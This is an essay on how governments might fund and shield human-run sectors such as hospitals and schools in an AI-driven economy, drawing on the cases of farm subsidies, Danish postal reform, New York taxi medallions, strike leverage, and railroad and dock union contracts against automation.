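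Part of the explanation is that supporting a smaller group costs everyone else less. Suppose a government wants to give every farmer $10,000 a year. Everyone else would pay about $6,700 each if farmers were 40% of the population, but only about $200 each if they were 2%, which few people would campaign against. A small group with a lot at stake can also organize more easily. And as people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food, so they mind higher food prices less.

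Human-run hospitals and schools would benefit from some of this, because they would become cheap relative to the economy's output and their staff already have unions and professional associations. But millions of taxpayers and shoppers paid for farm support, and each lost only a little. A tax on AI profits might fall on a few enormous firms, which can organize at least as well as nurses can. Korinek and Lockwood's consumption tax would spread the cost much more widely, so it might be easier to defend politically as well as more efficient.

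Farm support has also done little to keep people in farming. The number of farms in the European Union fell by more than a third between 2005 and 2020, despite large subsidies. Much of the money went to landowners, who bought machines. A hospital lobby might likewise protect hospital budgets while the hospitals replaced their staff with AI. Support in OECD countries also fell as a share of farm receipts, from about 37% in the late 1980s to less than 20% by around 2020.

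### Conflict and counter-mobilization

All of this assumes that people lose influence without much resistance. Petr Jedlička disputes that in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, contain feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process down. Past technological disruption provoked organized resistance, and many of the workers AI displaces will be skilled professionals who are well placed to organize. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union, with its tradition of workers' rights and social security, may absorb the shock better than the United States.

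Some evidence from the United States supports this. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Illinois banned AI therapy the following month. The pause on Texas data centers in 2026 also fits Jedlička's account. However, President Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

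So resistance is real, and scenarios that leave it out are incomplete. But these measures restrict AI or preserve the power to restrict it. None commits a government to pay for human workers every year, which would test voters' support more severely. Jedlička's own historical examples are also mixed. The Luddites, for example, broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 but had little lasting effect on its use.

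Jedlička also expects a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI to defend its expansion. He means employees of AI companies and their suppliers, but nurses paid from a tax on AI profits might join them, because a limit on AI that cut those profits would also cut the hospital budget. Workers in the human-run sector could therefore come to support the AI-run one, much as public employees in an oil state have an interest in the price of oil.

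### Four ways to fund the sector

A government that wanted to protect the sector from its successors could choose among several ways of paying for it.

| Funding | How a later government could end it | How it could shrink without a decision to cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly grant | Leave it out of the next budget | The grant falls behind costs |
| Earmarked tax | Repeal the tax or redirect the money | Taxpayers move away from whatever the law taxes |
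| Endowment | Change the payout rule or spend the capital | Investments do badly, or costs outgrow them |
| Constitutional guarantee | Amend the constitution | Courts interpret it narrowly |

An earmarked tax makes the sector depend on one source of revenue, which is risky even if the tax looks safer than a grant. One example is a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* summarizes objections by Dave Friedman, who notes that providers decide how their models divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the number of tokens without doing less work. He also says that prices per token have fallen roughly 200-fold a year. A tax set as a percentage of the price would soon raise very little per token, while a fixed tax per token would soon be far higher than the token's price.

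An endowment is harder to defund because it owns assets. At a real return of 3%, paying 20 units a year forever takes an endowment of about 667. That is nearly seven years of the original economy's output, but less than two years' worth once output reaches 400. Waiting makes the endowment cheaper relative to output, but by then the government would have to get the money from AI firms, and workers might have less political power to insist on it. Korinek and Lockwood therefore list public investment funds among the measures to take early.

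The government could also collect shares instead of cash. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for an equity tax that would give the public part ownership of generative AI firms. In the example, a 3.7% stake would supply the missing 13.3 units if the firms paid out all their profits. If they reinvested four fifths, the dividends would be only 2.7 units, and the fund would have to sell shares to cover the rest. Unlike a cash tax, shares usually carry votes, but a stake this small wouldn't let the public outvote other owners.

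Norway's oil fund relies on political restraint, because parliament can exceed the guideline that limits spending to the fund's expected real return, now estimated at 3% a year. Alaska's constitution protects its fund's principal, which may go only into income-producing investments, but it doesn't protect the annual dividend paid to residents. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that it needed a yearly appropriation like other spending. A hospital endowment with the same wording could keep all its capital while the hospitals received nothing.

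Brazil's constitution requires the federal government to spend at least 18% of its tax revenue on education, and states and municipalities at least 25%. In 2016, during a deep recession, Congress amended the constitution so that from 2018 the federal minimum would rise only with inflation. The link to revenue returned in 2023. If a human-run sector in a fast-growing AI economy were guaranteed 20% of output, the same amendment would guarantee it only a constant real budget. Without closing any hospitals, the government in the example would save 60 units a year, three times the sector's original cost.

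## How AI-run rivals take over a protected sector's functions

A hospital that stays open on guaranteed funding can still lose its patients. A shield usually covers a named activity, such as diagnosis, or a named organization, such as the public hospital system. Patients care about the function these serve, which is making them well. If an AI-run rival can serve that function in a way the shield doesn't cover, patients will go to the rival even though the hospital is still protected.

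Therapy is an early example. Illinois has banned AI therapy, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companions already offer people affection, patience and understanding, and that a growing number of people describe AI models as close friends. A state can stop companies from selling chatbots as therapists, but it can't easily stop someone from telling a companion app about her divorce every night. That is legal, and it may mean she never looks for a therapist.

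Each kind of shield leaves a different gap:

| Shield | What it covers | A way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Public budget | The hospital's income | Patients switch to cheap AI care, then object to the tax |
| Ownership rule | Who owns the organization | The organization contracts its work out to an AI supplier |
| Law | A named act, such as diagnosis | A rival sells "health information" instead |
| Contract | Jobs at one employer | A rival without such a contract takes the customers |
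| Buyers' preference | Purchases that people make themselves | People let an AI assistant choose the supplier |

### Why costs rise for those who stay

Suppose a public clinic has fixed costs of $60 million a year. It treats 80,000 people with simple complaints, who cost another $200 each, and 20,000 people with complex illnesses, who cost another $2,000 each. The total is $116 million, or $1,160 per patient.

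An AI-run service then starts selling health advice that it avoids calling diagnosis. It attracts 60,000 of the people with simple complaints, who are the easiest to win over because they risk little by trying it. The clinic's total costs fall only to $104 million, so its cost per patient rises to $2,600, even though its staff work as well as before.

If patients pay, the higher price drives more of them away and the cost per patient rises again. If taxpayers pay, the 60,000 who left are still paying for a clinic they don't use, and anyone who wants to close it can point out that its cost per patient has more than doubled. Farmers kept their subsidies as their sector shrank, but the people paying for those subsidies still needed food.

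Business customers may leave human-run organizations for faster AI-run ones. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Critch and Russell, who expect automated companies to prefer dealing with each other because they can complete trades faster. A human-run bank that needs a day to approve a loan could lose these companies as customers even if it offered better terms.

### Letters in Denmark

The Danish postal service began delivering letters in 1624. In recent years the state protected it by designating it the letter carrier for the whole country and covering its losses with public money, but people could send messages by e-mail instead, which didn't require that designation.

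Denmark's letter volume peaked at nearly 1.5 billion a year, according to Semafor's *Danish postal service stops delivering letters after 400 years* (2025). It fell to 196 million by 2020 and 147 million by 2023, according to *Denmark's postal reform*, an article from the Universal Postal Union, the United Nations agency for postal services. The government was one of the customers that left, and it now sends all official communications digitally, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Denmark's Postal Service Is About to Stop Delivering Physical Letters*.

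A carrier walks much the same route whether she has one letter for a street or ten. If the network's total cost had stayed the same, each of the 110 million letters sent in 2024 would have had to cover more than 13 times as much of it as a letter did at the peak. A postal service can limit the increase per letter by delivering less often, but that gives people another reason to send an e-mail.

Denmark started compensating its national operator, PostNord, in 2020. The UPU article gives an estimate of 150 million kroner ($23.4 million) for 2023, which is about one krone per letter, or $4 per resident. Denmark could easily have kept paying this, but few people still depended on letters, and in June 2023 a broad majority in parliament agreed to stop designating an operator. The new law took effect in January 2024. The price of a standard letter rose to about 29 kroner (roughly $4.50), which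 caused the number of letters to fall by more than 30% that year. PostNord blamed the law for the price increase. It delivered its last letter on December 30, 2025.

Danes can still send letters through a private company, DAO, which delivers them along with newspapers, magazines and parcels, so the products share the cost of each route. A transport ministry official told the Universal Postal Union that one lesson was that a country can preserve access to letters without preserving the traditional postal network. A health minister could use the same argument to justify closing a human-run hospital, provided everyone could still get treatment somewhere.

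### Taxis in New York

New York shielded its taxis more strictly by limiting the number of competitors. According to the Taxi Medallion Task Force (2020), which the city set up to study the industry's debt crisis, a 1937 law capped taxi licenses, known as medallions, at 13,595. By the 1940s there were 11,787 active medallions, and that number didn't change until 1996, even though Mayor Ed Koch tried to issue more in 1985.

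By 1987 the city's rules let medallion taxis pick up only people who hailed them on the street, while other licensed cars handled booked rides. This gap in what a medallion covered didn't matter much when booking meant phoning ahead. Once passengers could use a smartphone to book a car that arrived within minutes, the legal difference between booking and hailing hardly mattered to them.

New York City taxis provided 13 million rides in January 2013, 9.6 million in January 2016 and 6.7 million in January 2019, according to the Brooklyn Eagle (2025). Average daily fares per taxi fell by 52% between September 2013 and September 2019, to $225, according to the New York City Council's *Report of the Taxi Medallion Task Force* (2020). The average price of a medallion fell even further, from $1.25 million in 2012 to $188,000 in 2018, according to WEIS Radio.

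A medallion's price depends on what the owner has left after paying for the car, the fuel and the driver. Suppose a taxi took in $470 a day and cost $370 to run. If its income fell to $225 and its costs fell by 30%, its daily profit of $100 would become a loss of $34.

Medallion prices fell partly because of ride-hailing and partly because a credit bubble ended. Lenders had given drivers loans they couldn't repay, and the city, which made money from selling medallions, hadn't stopped them. A member of the task force says in iNFOnews' *Panel says 'mission-driven' investors should help cabbies* that by early 2020 about 3,000 drivers needed debt relief because they owed more than their medallions were worth.

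Four credit unions that had lent money for taxi medallions sued New York City in 2015 to make it enforce the taxis' exclusive right to street hails against Uber. The judge dismissed the case. CU Times' *Credit Unions Suffer Loss in Medallion Fight* (2015) quotes his view that nobody could reasonably have expected a medallion to be a "shield against the rapid technological advances of the modern world". In 2018 an appeals court rejected a similar claim by medallion owners, according to the New York Appellate Digest (2018). The court found that letting apps take bookings hadn't affected the owners' exclusive right to street hails, and that property doesn't include a right to be free from competition. The owners kept that exclusive right, but far fewer passengers wanted to hail a taxi on the street.

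Uber and DAO also relied on human workers, who earned money from the customers who switched, whereas an AI-run clinic might employ almost nobody. The cases are good evidence of how a shield can fail, but human workers would lose more to AI-run rivals.

### Where a shield held

Denmark kept some of its postal obligations. The state pays DAO to deliver to blind or visually impaired people, and small islands can apply for money from a public fund. DAO and PostNord receive compensation for handling international mail, which a postal treaty requires Denmark to maintain. If the market fails to cover part of the country, the transport minister can appoint an operator and pay it.

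These obligations probably survived because they cover small groups with poor alternatives, and so cost little. They also specify the service that people must receive, whoever provides it. This makes them hard to bypass, but they protect people who receive mail rather than postal workers. A human-run sector would need a rule that specified both the function and who had to perform it.

New York eventually did something closer to this in 2018, when it stopped issuing new licenses for most for-hire vehicles. It extended the freeze the following year. The city could limit the rivals themselves because their cars needed local licenses. But by then taxis had lost nearly half their rides, and millions of passengers had the apps on their phones. The same freeze in 2013 would have protected far more of the taxis' business.

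For the hospital, the equivalent would be an early law that reserved for humans any service that tells a person what illness she has, whatever the seller calls it. Such a law would be harder to avoid than one that covers only formal diagnosis, but it would also deprive the public of more useful services, such as an app that tells a parent at 3 a.m. whether a rash is dangerous.

### Human-run in name

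Competition also pushes protected organizations to imitate their rivals. The Taxi Medallion Task Force recommended better taxi apps and a study of driver earnings and costs that could inform demand-based pricing. An organization under similar pressure can hand most of its work to AI systems while staying open and keeping its protection.

Managers have good reasons to replace people with AI systems. Employers have to pay human workers a minimum wage, make social security contributions and meet safety standards. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems face few equivalent costs. Governments may have a further reason, because AI systems don't challenge authority out of personal conviction as human officials sometimes do.

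Staff might also use AI systems to save themselves time, whether or not their organization has approved it. A teacher with thirty essays to mark, or an official with a backlog of letters, could save hours by leaving the drafting to an AI system.

Unapproved use is also hard to detect. If doctors consult an AI model on their own phones, the hospital has no contract with the supplier and no record of what they asked, so it can't tell how much it depends on AI. It might find out only when the supplier withdraws the tool and work slows down.

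An organization can use AI for some tasks and still make its own decisions. A teacher who uses AI to write worksheets may have more time for her students, and a protected school that saves money this way is easier to defend. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helping people and displacing their influence as an open research question. One practical test is whether the organization could still do its work without AI.

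A caseworker in a benefits office might need an hour for each claim. If an AI system drafted the decisions and she needed only five minutes to read and sign each one, the office could process the same number of claims with a twelfth of the caseworkers. Every decision would still carry a human signature, even if caseworkers approved some drafts without checking them. But once the other caseworkers had left, the office couldn't go back without hiring and training eleven people for each one who stayed. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* describes this kind of lock-in as a common result of sunk costs and organizational routines, even where the technology isn't superior.

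### Competition between countries

A country that closed all these gaps at home would still have rivals abroad. If it forgoes AI's economic benefits, it may lose international influence to countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues add that relying on people for defense, economic development or regulation could put a state at a serious disadvantage against those that give AI systems more power.

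In *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), MacInnes and colleagues argue that competitive pressure strongly influences how far states support human flourishing. A technology that seems beneficial may leave people worse off if it makes unequal states more competitive. Under competition, they write, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." When states needed educated workers and willing soldiers, this pressure often favored states that treated people fairly well, but AI could reverse that effect.

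Some historical evidence suggests that rivalry speeds up the adoption of technology. *Technological Change and the International System* finds, from two centuries of data, that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated in a few states. Governments adopt them partly to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. The pressure therefore varies over time, and a country with no close rival can adopt more slowly. The study does not measure whether states become less equal as a result of adopting technology.

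A country's losses also depend on which sectors it shields. Suppose two countries start with equal output, and one grows by 20% a year. If the other protects human work in research and industry and grows by only 18%, its economy will be 29% smaller than its rival's after 20 years. If it instead protects hospitals, at a constant cost of 5% of output, and otherwise grows just as fast, its economy will be 5% smaller. International rivalry is thus a fairly weak argument against human-run hospitals and schools, but a much stronger one against human-run weapons design or industrial planning, where people would have more influence over the rest of society.

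### What a country can keep out

Many services are also local. A hospital in Ohio can lose a hip operation to a clinic in Singapore only if the patient is willing to fly there. New York had the power to limit Uber's cars because they had to drive on the city's streets, even though the software could have run anywhere. Medical advice, tutoring and legal drafting are more exposed because a foreign supplier can deliver them over the internet.

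For goods and services that do cross borders, a government can set conditions on imports. The European Union has banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones since the late 1980s. The United States won a case against the ban at the World Trade Organization and imposed retaliatory tariffs in 1999, but the EU kept the ban. A rule that humans must make certain decisions would be harder to enforce. Inspectors can test meat and visit farms, but a foreign company could falsely claim that a doctor wrote an AI system's report.

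Large markets have an advantage here, because suppliers will accept many conditions to keep selling to them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules through global companies the "Brussels effect". The effect works best when following one rule everywhere is cheaper for a company than making separate versions. A company could easily employ human reviewers for its European customers alone, so a European rule requiring them might protect Europeans without changing much elsewhere.

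Governments facing the same rivalry don't all respond the same way either. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) argue that the strategies of the United States, China and the EU in their competition over technology depend on domestic features, such as constitutional powers and relations between government and industry. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, and criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming a fairly uniform rollout. Some human-run sectors could therefore survive in one region after disappearing in another.

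But a region that adopts AI more slowly may become a smaller share of the world market. The EU could keep its beef ban partly because hundreds of millions of fairly rich people live there. If the rest of the world's spending grew much faster than Europe's, an AI supplier would lose less by refusing Europe's conditions and selling elsewhere.

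## What would stop if the people in these sectors stopped working

Even if Europe or another large market manages to keep its human-run sectors open, the people who work there may have little leverage, because a strike puts pressure on AI-run firms or the state only if they lose something from it.

### A strike of fitness instructors

Fernando Borretti argues in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2026) that people could all have jobs in an AI-run economy and still be powerless. Today, truck drivers can halt an economy by striking, soldiers can mutiny, and police officers can stand aside while a protest brings down a government. Even the most powerful people depend on these workers, which limits how badly they can treat them.

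Borretti then grants Imas's forecast that people who lose their jobs to AI will find new ones in the relational sector. He says nothing would happen if all the world's podcasters, boutique fitness instructors, personal chefs or craft brewers went on strike. Their jobs may be nicer than factory work and pay better, but nobody else's production depends on them. He contrasts them with medieval peasants, who grew all the food but were too poor, illiterate and scattered to act together. People in a relational economy would be educated and in constant contact, but they would have nothing vital to withhold.

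He condenses this into a condition. A group has a say in the political order of its state if and only if it has

(violence or work) and coordination

Work here means work the state can't do without, and coordination means the ability to act together. Voters in modern democracies rarely threaten violence, so Borretti thinks their power comes from their work. AI could take that power away by doing the vital jobs. He also expects AI-controlled drones to defeat people armed with rifles, and surveillance to become so cheap that a government could assign an AI analyst to every citizen.

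One of the difficulties Borretti raises is that Soviet citizens could read, had fairly modern communications and did all the country's work, yet didn't win political rights. He argues that surveillance and censorship kept them from coordinating. He thinks saying that the state would have killed them isn't enough to explain this, because then no dictatorship would ever have become a democracy.

If power comes from material work, countries should have become more authoritarian as their workers moved from factories to offices, but they became less so. Borretti replies that the remaining material work is as vital as ever. Services make up about 80% of the French economy, but workers in the other 20% can still paralyze the country, and office workers benefit from that power without doing anything. He doesn't much like this reply because it is hard to falsify. Countries could stay democratic until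 AI takes over the last material jobs, so no one could tell before then whether he was right.

His reply also makes an odd distinction, because official statistics count truck drivers and dockworkers, his own examples, as service workers. The distinction should depend on whether other people can manage without the work, which economists have ways of measuring.

### Sales share and its limits

Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, gives a simple estimate of how much an economy depends on a sector. In an efficient economy, a small disruption to a sector reduces total output by about

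(sector's sales / GDP) × percentage fall in the sector's productivity

If a sector's sales equal 10% of GDP, a 1% disruption to it reduces GDP by about 0.1%, whatever the sector makes. If the same were true of strikes, a large relational sector would have a lot of leverage simply because people spent so much on it, and Borretti would be wrong.

But a strike isn't a small disruption. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extend the theorem to larger ones, where the loss also depends on how easily others can replace what the sector makes. They find that accounting for this almost triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. A Marginal Revolution blog post on their work, *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017), adds that oil prices rose rapidly before almost all US recessions, which is hard to explain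 by the size of the oil sector.

For a worked example, suppose that grid maintenance and live music each make up 10% of an economy's output. Neither is really that large, but giving them the same size isolates the effect of substitution. Between grid maintenance and everything else, the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.2, because little can replace a working power line. For live music it is 5, because people who miss a concert can enjoy something else. If a strike leaves one sector producing a fraction h of its usual output and nothing else changes, total output falls from 1 to

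(0.1 × h^ρ + 0.9)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

| Cut in the sector's output | Loss estimated from sales share | Loss if musicians strike | Loss if grid crews strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 5% | 5.3% | 20% |
| 90% | 9% | 10% | 82% |

A 1% cut in work costs the economy the same in either sector, as Hulten's theorem implies. If a strike stops half the work, the loss is nearly four times as large for grid crews as for musicians. If it stops 90% of the work, the loss is eight times as large.

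The losses also fall on different people. When musicians strike, mostly their audiences lose. A power failure stops AI-run factories and data centers as well, which gives their owners a reason to make concessions.

### Evidence on positional power

*In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) modeled how the Covid-19 lockdown would affect the UK economy. For the model, industry analysts said whether each of 55 industries could keep producing for two months without a given input. Steelmakers, for example, can't do without iron and energy but can do without restaurants.

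*Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that the analysts rated 477 pairs of industry and input as critical and 2,338 as non-critical, so about one in six of the pairs in these two groups was critical. In May 2020 the researchers used this approach to predict that UK output in the second quarter would be 21.5% below its level at the end of 2019. The official estimate was later 22.1%.

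Sociologists have studied the same question from the workers' side, under the name "positional power". The main early work is by Luca Perrone, including *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (1983). He used Italy's input-output tables, which show what industries buy from each other, to estimate how far a strike in one industry would disrupt the rest. Kim Moody reports in *In Search of Worker Strategy* (2023) that Perrone found positional power had some effect on wages but little on how often workers went on strike. Moody suggests that the threat of a strike may have been enough to win higher pay.

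Wallace, Rubin and Griffin (1989) applied the idea to the United States in *The positional power of American labor, 1963–1977*. *Structural Leverage at Work*, a 2026 conference paper that builds on this research, studies occupations instead of industries, because an electricity company employs both line workers and marketing staff, and only the line workers could cause a blackout. The paper combines US input-output tables with data on who works where to measure how far a stoppage in one occupation would spread downstream, how central the occupation is, and whether it connects parts of the economy that otherwise have few links.

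Wright (2000), in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, calls the power workers get from their place in the economy "structural" and the power they get from unions, parties and other collective organizations "associational". These correspond roughly to Borretti's work and coordination. Structural power may be of little use without associational power. Moody cites Katy Fox-Hodess, who studied dockworkers in Latin America and found that port unions tend to be weak where unions in general are weak, even though ports are vital.

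Wright also argues that as workers' associational power grows, it at first hurts employers, but beyond some point it can help them. Strong unions can organize training, for example, and workers with secure jobs are more willing to accept new technology. Employers benefit in this way only if they need their workers' cooperation, so it wouldn't help human-run sectors bargain with AI-run ones. An AI-run firm gains nothing from better training for people it doesn't employ.

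### Six sectors compared

Any ranking of human-run sectors in an AI-run economy has to be a judgment, since no such economy exists yet. A good start is to ask a version of the question that Pichler and colleagues' analysts answered, namely whether the AI-run sector could continue for two months without the work. Harm to people matters too, but mainly if they can pass the pressure on to the government or to AI-run firms. From most leverage to least, a plausible order is:

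| Sector | Could the AI-run sector continue for two months? | Harm to people | What limits the leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid maintenance | Probably not, once storms and faults had damaged enough lines | Severe after the first long blackout | Repair robots; data centers with their own generators |
| Police | Perhaps, with private guards | Severe if disorder spreads | AI surveillance and drones |
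| Care | Yes | Deaths within days, or even hours | Nurses' reluctance to harm patients; AI-run care |
| Courts | Mostly, though disputes would pile up | Serious for people awaiting a ruling | Private arbitration; AI rulings |
| Teaching | Yes | Slow, apart from lost childcare | AI tutors |
| Arts | Yes | Mostly lost enjoyment | Recordings and AI-made entertainment |

Police officers rank high because they do vital work and a government may need their force to stay in office, which are Borretti's two sources of power. Restrepo also lists policing and infrastructure maintenance as possible bottleneck work. He classes judicial work as supplementary, and firms that trade with each other could indeed settle many disputes privately.

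Borretti's examples leave out nurses and childcare workers, who are also on Imas's list. A nurses' strike does far more harm than a craft brewers' strike, so Borretti's conclusion is too sweeping for care work. But care workers and teachers would have less leverage than they do now. When schools close today, parents stay home with their children and employers lose the parents' labor. If AI systems do those jobs, a teachers' strike doesn't disrupt employers, and a hospital strike no longer delays anyone's return to a job the economy needs.

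### Why bottlenecks attract automation

Grid crews have the most leverage, which is also an extra reason to replace them. Suppose the economy in the worked example produces $1 billion a day, and each year there is a 10% chance of a ten-day strike that halves one sector's output. The expected loss is about $200 million a year if the sector is the grid and $53 million if it is live music. The country could therefore justify spending up to $200 million a year, on top of the wages it would save, on machines that prevented the loss from grid strikes.

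The crews could keep doing the everyday work and still lose nine tenths of their leverage. If standby robots could take over within a day, a ten-day strike would cost $200 million instead of $2 billion.

Growth makes the pressure stronger. Restrepo explains that AI wouldn't simply specialize in some bottleneck work and leave the rest to people, because the part done by AI would keep expanding while the human part stayed roughly fixed, and an economy can't keep growing unless all its bottlenecks expand together. In the worked example, a law reserves grid maintenance for people, whose output grows by 2% a year while everything else grows by 20%. After 20 years, total output is 2.6 times its starting level, when it could have been 38 times without the law. If the law reserved live music instead, output would still be 34 times its starting level.

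Economic growth depends little on music, so a country could easily leave music to people, but musicians have little leverage for the same reason. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that much of the work people now do for a living may prove unnecessary for growth and "may never be automated."

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues instead that the economy will still need people, because the bottleneck will be the cost of having humans verify what AI systems produce. People would move into work such as checking results, setting goals and accepting liability. They would have a great deal of leverage if nothing else could do the checking. But firms would have as strong a reason to automate verification as to automate any other bottleneck, so the argument depends on whether AI systems can learn to check each other reliably.

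Partial automation can also increase the leverage of the people who remain. According to Moody, the researcher Nantina Vgontzas argued that Amazon's AI-driven technology had largely cancelled out its warehouse workers' positional power. Moody disagrees, because people still load the trucks, pick and pack the goods, and fix faults where work passes from one machine to another. If five people run a process that used to need a hundred, each can stop more of it than before. They lose that leverage only when machines can do the last few jobs, and Bara's argument about physical work suggests that grid repairs could be among the last to be automated.

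Governments may also legally restrict strikes by vital workers long before machines can replace them. Fox-Hodess argues that the more strategic an industry is, the more likely the state is to intervene in a labor dispute, as US presidents have done with dockworkers and railroad workers. Intervening is harder if the state needs people to enforce its orders, which is one reason the police matter so much in the ranking.

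### Votes, legitimacy and public sympathy

People can also have influence without being able to stop production. Moody says American teachers have a "political" kind of strategic power, which they showed in a recent wave of strikes. Borretti calls retired people the most powerful group in every Western country, although they have no jobs. He thinks institutional inertia of this kind is the most likely reason his prediction might fail.

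Pensioners' power is a serious problem for Borretti's condition, because they rely on neither violence nor work. He explains their power by saying that the people who do have the jobs and the guns keep the system going to avoid chaos. If that is right, pensioners' votes count because soldiers, officials and workers accept election results. AI systems could eventually take over those roles too. But Borretti gives no evidence for his explanation. Pensioners might also benefit from laws and habits that would last long after governments stopped needing workers.

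David Duvenaud, who cowrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that voters may elect politicians who promise to keep humans in control, but that competition will prevent those politicians from keeping the promise. The pause on Texas data centers suggests that elected officials have more freedom to act than he describes, at least for now.

Duvenaud also expects that people without jobs would have only activism left. He thinks governments would restrict protest to survive if 30% or 40% of the population had time to block roads all day. Human-run sectors would reduce that danger by keeping people busy, but would also leave them less time to defend their interests.

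A strike also probably loses sympathy faster the more harm it does. Nurses can win public support by keeping emergency wards open, but then the strike does less harm. An upstream strike can even turn workers against each other. *The Cost of Upstream Strikes* examines an aerospace strike that led, after 26 days, to mass layoffs at an aircraft plant whose own workers weren't striking. Assembly costs there rose by 47%, and the dispute caused a lasting split between the two unions involved.

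Combining the two kinds of influence might work better than either alone. Grid crews could cause the harm, and millions of nurses, teachers and their families could make it politically difficult for the government to break the strike. Moody thinks such wider support can decide whether strategic workers hold out against the state. But the crews would have to be willing to use their leverage for everyone else. The historian Nelson Lichtenstein points out that after the United Auto Workers won recognition at General Motors in 1937, well-placed workers gained from unofficial strikes that sometimes got others laid off.

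A government could also buy the crews' loyalty, as rentier states do with their armies. Paying 10,000 grid workers an extra $1 million a year each would cost $10 billion, while giving 100 million voters an extra $10,000 each would cost $1 trillion.

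## Union contracts and strikes against automation, and how long they held

In the past century, a few unions had enough leverage to write limits on machinery into their contracts, and several later gave up those limits in exchange for money or job guarantees. These contracts are the closest precedent for an agreement that stops a hospital from replacing its nurses with AI.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

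Steam locomotives needed a fireman to keep the fire going. Diesels didn't, and when American railroads started running diesel passenger trains in the early 1930s, they put only an engineer in the cab. In 1935 the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen threatened to strike one railroad and won a fireman on its diesel passenger trains. In February 1937 most of the country's railroads agreed to put a fireman on nearly every diesel except light yard engines.

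The railroads agreed to employ firemen on diesels when it cost them very little. In 1937 they had 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives, according to the *Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 208* (1985), written by a panel that Ronald Reagan appointed to look into the last stage of the dispute. Horowitz, in *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads*, cites an estimate from the time that extra wages would come to $445,000 a year, and the union expected about 700 more jobs. But diesels had replaced steam by 1959, and by 1963 the dispute covered some 30,000 jobs.

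The union's power came from the damage a rail strike would do. In 1950 it struck selected railroads for six days to get a second fireman on some diesels. It didn't get one, but the new agreement kept the requirement for one fireman, with a few exceptions. The risk of a damaging strike eventually led the federal government to intervene. A presidential commission held 96 days of hearings and concluded in 1962 that freight and yard diesels didn't need firemen. When a national strike was about to start in 1963, Congress passed a law sending the issue to binding arbitration. Presidential Emergency Board No. 177's *PEB 177 Report* (1970) calls it the first law in US history to impose compulsory arbitration to prevent a national rail strike.

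The arbitrators let the railroads eliminate most of the jobs, though the union could choose 10% of the freight and yard jobs in each district to keep a fireman. Each fireman's treatment depended mainly on how long he had worked. Those with two years or less got severance pay and left at once. Those with two to ten years could keep working as firemen unless the railroad moved them to comparable jobs, in which case it guaranteed their earnings for five years. Most with more than ten years kept their right to work as firemen. By the railroads' count, about 18,000 firemen lost their positions in two years.

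Even then the job didn't disappear. A 1972 agreement no longer required firemen on any particular freight or yard job but kept them in passenger service and as trainee engineers. In 1985 the firemen's committees voted 46 to 43 against a national agreement because it opened the way to abolishing their craft. Every other group in their union had already approved it. Reagan's panel recommended eliminating the remaining firemen's jobs as people left. *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*, in the Los Angeles Times, put the number of those jobs at about 5,000. The panel also called the firemen's survival for 22 years after the arbitration award a tribute to their bargaining.

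The same union did much worse in Canada. The Canadian Pacific Railway proposed in 1956 to drop firemen from freight and yard diesels, and a royal commission agreed that they were not needed there. The firemen struck in May 1958. Horowitz reports that the other railway unions gave them too little support, so the trains kept running, and the strike collapsed in three days. Firemen who had joined before April 1953 kept their jobs, and the railroad offered those who joined in the next three years other work where it was available. Those who joined later got only preference over outside applicants.

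The Canadian firemen had little leverage of their own. Unless engineers and conductors also stopped work, a strike only showed that the trains could run without firemen.

### Dockers on the West Coast

West Coast dockers did work that ships couldn't do without, and they had built up rules that slowed it down. One rule limited crane sling loads to 2,100 pounds. Another, set by custom, put eight men in a ship's hold. Cargo that arrived on pallets had to be set down on the dock, where dockers might take it off the pallet and restack it before loading.

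The dockers' union, the ILWU, could close ports along the whole West Coast, and employers couldn't move the ports elsewhere. Its leaders still doubted that they could hold out, because shippers were turning to trucks and trains for some cargo and a long fight might have brought in the government. According to Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979), the union informally decided in 1957 to let employers "buy out the property rights" that dockers had acquired in their work rules.

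The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) allowed employers to use labor-saving machines, reduce gang sizes and stop double handling. In return, they paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million. The fund paid for pensions and similar benefits and guaranteed a certain number of hours' pay per week.

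The guarantee covered only men who were already fully registered, and only hours lost to the new methods, not to a drop in trade. If the money ran short, the guarantee shrank in proportion. Employers could withhold up to $13,650 for each day that the union broke the agreement with a stoppage.

FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million by 1966. The fund's $29 million equaled about 15 cents for every dollar saved, though dockers also received wage increases.

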